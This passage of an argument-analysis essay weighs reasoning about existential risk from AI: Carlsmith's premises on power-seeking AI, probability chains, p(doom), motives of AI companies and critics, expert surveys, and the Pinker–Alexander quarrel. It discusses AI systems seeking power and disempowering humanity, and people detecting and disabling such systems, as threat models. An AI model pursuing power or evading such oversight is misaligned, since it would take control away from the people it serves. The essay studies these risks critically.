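Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain because of AI progress since 2021, but keeps the other four figures, would get about 10% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099).

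Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. The answer ranges from about 1% with low estimates for each premise to about 40% with high ones, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were in mind. The scenario also felt to Carlsmith like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are generally wrong.

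On the other hand, the result leaves out some dangers. A system might seek power without meeting all the conditions in premise 1, or someone might build one out of curiosity despite having little incentive to. Carlsmith therefore describes the result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### How linked steps change the answer

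Critics of the case for AI risk often point out how much has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. In the interview *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), the speaker objects that "a long set of decisions" must come before anything happens in the real world. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) similarly objects that a catastrophe is easy to imagine but would require many things to go "consistently and infallibly wrong".

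If six steps each have an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262), by the same arithmetic as in a slippery slope. This calculation is wrong if 80% is the chance of each step considered by itself and the steps are linked.

Suppose developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of the six steps has a 95% chance of happening if they are careless and a 65% chance if they are careful. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six happen is about 41% (half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.65⁶). If the first few steps happened, that would be a sign that developers were careless, which would make the later steps more likely. Someone who treated the steps as independent would get 26% (0.8⁶) and understate the risk.

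Links between the premises can also lower the risk. An AI accident that cost $1 trillion might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible. Carlsmith takes this into account by giving premise 5, that such failures grow until humanity is disempowered, a probability of only 40%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid such calculations altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he discusses the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

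According to Yudkowsky, people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They avoid very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If someone divides a near-certain event into 20 stages and gives each 90%, the event appears to have only about a 12% chance.

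These are good reasons to check an estimate, but they don't show that multiplying conditional probabilities is a fallacy. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or a wrong list of steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in a forecasting project who recalls that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter complains that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

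Carlsmith took some precautions against these mistakes, including rewriting the argument with only three premises. The resulting estimate was still about 5%, though Carlsmith admits to deliberately making the figures consistent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

### Many routes and vivid stories

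Part of the disagreement is about how many conditions a catastrophe requires. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, Carlsmith describes a catastrophe that requires six conditions, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. If three independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 27% (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271).

People who warn about AI can misuse this calculation in the same ways that sceptics misuse chains. If all three routes depend on the same mistake by developers, the total could be as low as 10%. Someone who lists 20 routes and is reluctant to give any of them less than 5% will arrive at a chance of disaster of at least 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.642).

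Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne model four ways humanity could survive AI. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity might ban it, its goals might lead it to spare us, or people might detect and disable any system that threatened us. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail. The table shows some of their examples, with the chance that each protection works if the ones before it have failed.

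| | Science stalls | Ban | Good goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They rightly conclude that a person needs a lot of confidence in these protections to think the risk is negligible, but the confidence required isn't always extreme. Someone who gives each of the four protections about a 68% chance of working gets a risk of 1%. A fifth protection with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column. Their figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of population or autonomy as destruction.

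Stories create the opposite danger to long calculations, because adding details makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. "A pupil's cigarette will start a fire at the school" is more vivid than "there will be a fire at the school", but it can't be more probable. Cowen similarly argues that, with AI, destruction is much easier to describe than the many adjustments a society makes to cope. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future.

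This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a detailed scenario is likely, but the scenario can still illustrate what could happen. A locksmith who explains how a burglar could get in through the bathroom window isn't predicting that a burglar will use it, and showing that the window is too small wouldn't prove that the house is secure.

### What does a probability of doom tell us?

People in the debate often sum up their views in a single number, "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it and that people mean different things by "doom", including extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries to divide the number into its parts, but offers only "rough numerical guesses" loosely based on experts' stories.

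A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast. Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, so it is mostly a report of what the speaker believes. A number is still more informative than a phrase like "distant possibility", which, as Alexander complains, could mean 1% or 33%.

People can have different reasons for giving the same probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose two people both say 10%. One thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, and that it would certainly kill us. The other is certain that someone will build one, but thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be safe. The first might want governments to make sure nobody ever builds it, while the second might want more research on making it safe. Carlsmith's six figures are more useful than the final 5% because a critic can see which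 of them to dispute.

### Can huge stakes justify acting on a tiny chance?

Some people avoid arguing about the number by saying that any chance of extinction, however small, is a reason to stop AI. In standard form:

1. AI has at least a tiny chance of causing human extinction.
2. Human extinction would be an enormous loss.
3. (Unstated) Any chance of an enormous loss justifies any cost of preventing it.
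4. Therefore, we should stop developing AI.

Simple arithmetic supports premise 3. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10 quadrillion future people, a one-in-a-billion chance of it means an average loss of 10 million lives. But by the same arithmetic, we should hand our wallets to a stranger who promises a large enough reward tomorrow. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

The premise also supports opposite conclusions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that advanced AI might reduce the risk of human extinction from other causes. If a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will cause extinction is enough reason to stop it, a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will prevent extinction by a plague is enough reason to hurry. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell which is larger.

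The argument is much better when the probability isn't tiny. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any year. If Carlsmith's 5% is even roughly right, the risk from AI is more like the risk of a house fire than like the stranger's promise. A better version of the argument is that a substantial chance of extinction justifies a precaution if there is good evidence that the precaution reduces the risk without too many drawbacks. That evidence is needed however high the stakes are, because a badly designed precaution might do nothing or even increase the danger.

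### Verdicts

Neither argument from ignorance can be repaired to show what will happen. The demand for evidence of safety is sound as a rule for action when waiting would do much less harm than it might prevent. Hattiangadi's argument is sound only if weakened to a warning against confidence about dates. Häggström's reply is sound as stated, since he claims only that Hattiangadi's argument would rule out nearly every forecast about technology.

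Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is can't justify the conclusion that it is safe, and Alexander's criticism of that inference is sound apart from the 50% rule. Cowen's advice to go ahead is sound for technologies whose failures people can survive and correct. The objection that predictions of doom can't be tested is sound against predictions with no date and no signs that would appear beforehand, but not against Carlsmith's.

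Carlsmith's argument gives good reason to take the risk seriously, though its final figure is only a rough guess. The objection that too many things have to go wrong is sound if the critic uses conditional probabilities and considers other routes to catastrophe. Yudkowsky's objection is useful as a list of mistakes to check for in multi-step estimates, but it isn't a good reason to avoid making them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument is sound if they claim only that anyone who calls the risk negligible must say what will protect us and why it will probably work.

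The argument that any chance of extinction justifies stopping AI can't be fixed without dropping the word "any". A weaker argument is sound: a substantial chance of extinction justifies precautions that are likely to work without unreasonable drawbacks.

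## Do the two sides answer the argument or attack the person?

Because the danger of AI is hard to estimate, many people judge claims about it by who is making them. Sceptics ask what AI companies gain by predicting doom, and people who fear AI ask who pays the sceptics. These questions are sometimes fair, but they are supposed to help us judge the arguments and can end up replacing them.

### When a speaker's motive matters

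The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Outsiders can't easily check what an AI company's staff believe, so they have to decide whether to trust Coxon, which makes facts about him relevant. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, and so forfeited them. Few people would give up that much to take part in a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also said publicly that Coxon was right.

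Coxon's sincerity doesn't settle whether AI could kill us all, because sincere people are often wrong. A selfish motive wouldn't settle it either. A roofer who says that tiles are missing from your roof wants the work, but you can check by looking at the roof.

A strong motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company's staff really fear a catastrophe. If the company would announce this fear 90% of the time whether or not it was real, the announcement leaves the chance at 50%. If a departing employee would report the fear 60% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report raises the chance to about 86% (0.6 / 0.7).

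Some claims about AI rest partly on argument and partly on trust. For example, Anthropic's redactions mean that readers have to take parts of METR's assessment of the company on trust, so they can reasonably ask what both organizations stand to gain from the assessment's conclusion.

### Do companies predict doom for profit?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe out of self-interest. One is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Another adds a motive to the Distraction Argument, claiming that companies want to draw attention away from present harms. The most popular version is that the companies seek regulatory capture, bending regulation to their own advantage so that AI is left to a few big firms.

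In standard form:

1. AI companies warn that AI could destroy humanity.
2. These warnings benefit the companies.
3. (Unstated) If a warning benefits the people who give it, they give it for that reason and don't believe it.
4. (Unstated) If people don't believe their own warning, it is false.
5. Therefore, AI will not destroy humanity.

Premise 3 doesn't account for warnings that are both profitable and sincere, as when a dentist tells a patient to come back for a filling. Premise 4 makes the argument an ad hominem fallacy. Many people who repeat the claim stop before premise 4 and conclude only that the warnings are insincere. Alexander replies to that conclusion.

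Alexander argues first that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases show that people can fear AI without sharing a company's motive for saying so. But they are hand-picked, and researchers who leave a company unworried about AI don't make the news.

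The words "just as" are also stronger than the evidence supports. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews can't measure how common a view is, but they are a reason to doubt that the two groups worry equally about everything.

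Alexander also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude, but commercial interests could still influence what he says now, such as which rules he proposes.

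Finally, Alexander says that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that says its product might kill everyone gives customers a reason to leave and governments a reason to step in. According to Duncan, more than two dozen members of Congress called for action after Coxon resigned. The risk of driving away customers and inviting regulation is a good objection to the advertising explanation, but not to the regulatory capture explanation, because a company seeking regulatory capture would want governments to step in. If a safety rule cost every developer $100 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would lose all of it. Companies also try foolish things, so a plan being foolish doesn't prove that nobody adopted it.

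Another reason people doubt the warnings is that the companies keep building AI. *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth, 2026) describes the natural reaction of someone who learns that developers sincerely expect disaster and continue at full speed: "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" The developers' conduct doesn't show that the danger is unreal, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes. It also isn't good evidence of insincerity, because a developer may think that a less careful rival will build the same thing anyway. vitalik.eth accepts that people hold this view and fairly criticizes the plan itself, which in practice amounts to racing.

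Critics can repair the corporate-plot argument by making it about rules instead of motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That could be true even if everyone involved were sincere. Since people tend to overlook the flaws in a rule that benefits them, lawmakers should get independent advice on any rule that AI companies propose. But this conclusion doesn't establish how dangerous AI is.

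### Who pays for the backlash?

Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, called the affair over Coxon's resignation a psy-op, or psychological manipulation campaign. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should be equally suspicious of Musk's accusation, since he is a competitor.

People worried about AI have made the same kind of charge against their critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting criticism of AI safety. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, is a "doomer cult". Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups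 that oppose regulation. One belonged to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups.

This evidence is stronger than that behind most accusations of this kind, but it doesn't show that industry money caused the backlash. Johnston picked accounts that were already promoting the criticism, so the analysis shows which of them were loudest but can't show how many critics have ties to industry. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden spike, but so would thousands of people reacting separately to a post with 173 million views. Payments for particular posts, or instructions sent to several accounts, would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

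Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry. So people don't need industry money to be sceptical about AI risk, or a job at Anthropic to fear AI. Alexander is less even-handed when he remarks in passing that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, "runs a $3 billion AI company". LeCun worked for Facebook in 2019, but he didn't yet have that company and was already rejecting fears of power-seeking AI. His early statements are therefore evidence of his sincerity if Amodei's are evidence of his.

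Even a paid critic can have a good argument. One of the nine lines of attack is that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. A useful reply is that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that reply is equally good regardless of who paid for the tweet.

Duncan makes a different case against the people who warn about AI, based on their community. He describes the loudest of them as products of a 25-year-old internet subculture, and recounts a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people contemplated the possible end of humanity. He also writes about the group's sexual relationships and about workshops that former participants call coercive. Duncan argues that we need to understand these people to judge how serious their warning is.

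Some of this matters if members of the group want the public to trust them to oversee AI. It also affects how much weight their agreement deserves, because friends who have persuaded one another did not reach their views independently. But their rituals and love lives have no bearing on whether training reliably gives an AI the goals its developers intend.

### What can experts tell us?

People appeal to authority when they argue that we should accept a claim because an expert makes it. This is reasonable when astronomers predict an eclipse, because they agree with one another and have been right many times. But experts on AI disagree about existential risk, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

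People who warn about AI often appeal to authority. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is one sentence that calls reducing that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no argument, so any force it has comes from its signatories. Zeteo's article lists nine experts who warn that AI could kill us all, but anyone could also list nine who disagree.

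Such lists also mix different predictions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

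Surveys are better than lists because the person making the argument doesn't choose who agrees. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and published the results in September 2026. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Alexander, over half put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation.

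"Over half" might be a large increase on the previous survey or almost none, so it doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. For that previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

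In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the team randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. One asks about any future advances in AI, another only about humans' inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other two. But a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the difference shows how rough these guesses are. It is also unclear how much of each figure reflects extinction rather than disempowerment.

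The 2023 survey may also be biased, because 15% of the people invited responded and they may differ from those who didn't. If 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the others would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. That is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. In 2024 the team also asked people why they had declined the survey. Only 12 answered, and two of them partly objected to what such research might lead to.

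Grace works for a group that worries about existential risk, and some critics suspect that the survey was meant to please its funders. This is another argument from motive, and readers can answer it by checking the questions and methods, which are public. Criticism of the wording is more useful. In an earlier study, people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why changing the question had such a large effect.

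The average estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. Asking more sources doesn't help if they copy one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question the researchers had answered, and warns that the models' answers probably repeat published polls.

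Being good at building AI may not make someone good at predicting its effects, or even its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Expert opinion still refutes the claim that nobody who understands AI is worried. Expert disagreement also makes it hard to call the risk negligible merely because some experts do. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 10% and half at 0.1%. If we trust both halves equally, the average is about 5%. To get below 0.5%, we would have to give the unworried half about 96% of the weight, and we would need a reason for doing so.

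The surveys don't establish a consensus that catastrophe is likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat, and cites the finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave less than 10%. Support for more safety research is much closer to a consensus, but a person can share it while thinking catastrophe is improbable.

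### Opponents who are easier to beat

As Boudry observed, we can recognize a straw man only by checking what the opponent said. That is harder when the opponent is a movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who fear AI. They run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the dispute, but their complaint is easy to check and largely true. A critic can avoid the problem by naming one author and answering that author's argument.

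Sceptics set up a straw man when they treat the paperclip maximizer as the whole case for AI risk. Bostrom used paperclips only to illustrate his point that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Pinker set up another straw man when he attributed "perfect omniscience" to doomers' superintelligence, since Alexander's argument doesn't require it.

In November Pinker criticized a fairer target, the deadly ending of *AI 2027*. This isn't a straw man, since Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. But the ending is only one account of how a catastrophe could happen, and refuting it wouldn't affect Carlsmith's argument.

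People who warn about AI also attack a straw man, the sceptic who thinks AI is harmless. According to the subtitle on Pinker's first letter, the dangers of AI are real. Robbins jokes that Pinker and Alexander are evading each other more than quarrelling, because both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Listing cyberattacks and accidents doesn't refute Pinker, who could accept every item and still doubt that AI will wipe us out.

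Some people do hold the extreme view. Johnston reports that President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax. It is accurate to attribute that view to Trump, but not to sceptics in general.

### The personal quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post, Alexander accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that "we're only scared of AI because we're male" and that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted.

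Pinker replied six days later, apologising for any inadvertent offence and praising Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He declined the debate, saying that such events reward clever put-downs and reduce complex questions to two sides. He said he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid", and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

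In October Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before "directly impugning" his honor, and admitted he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on stage.

Alexander complained about attacks on "us", including other people's attacks that Pinker had shared. Pinker denied insulting Alexander personally. Both could be right if Pinker shared posts that mocked people who fear AI without naming Alexander, but a reader would have to check the posts to know.

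Calling a scenario preposterous is neither an argument nor an ad hominem attack. Saying that people fear AI because they are male would be an ad hominem attack if it were given as a reason to reject their conclusion, because men and women can check the same premises. "Dishonorable" is a harsher word and criticizes a person's conduct. But an insult is a fallacy only when it replaces a reason, and Alexander did not argue that Pinker was wrong about AI because he had behaved badly.

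### Verdicts

No version of the corporate-plot argument is a good reason to think AI is safe, but the argument is sound if it concludes only that lawmakers should get independent advice on rules that would benefit the companies proposing them. Alexander's reply is sound if it claims only that many of the warnings are sincere. Johnston's argument is sound if limited to the claim that people with an interest in weak regulation helped amplify the backlash, which doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Duncan's argument is sound where we have to take the community's word for something, but it doesn't answer the community's arguments.

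Expert opinion is a good reason to investigate the risk and not to assume it is negligible, but it can't establish how large the risk is or that catastrophe is likely. An argument against the idea of an omniscient machine, the idea of a paperclip maximizer, or the view that there is no danger is sound only against people who hold that view. Pinker is right that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person, but that doesn't show whether he attacked only ideas.
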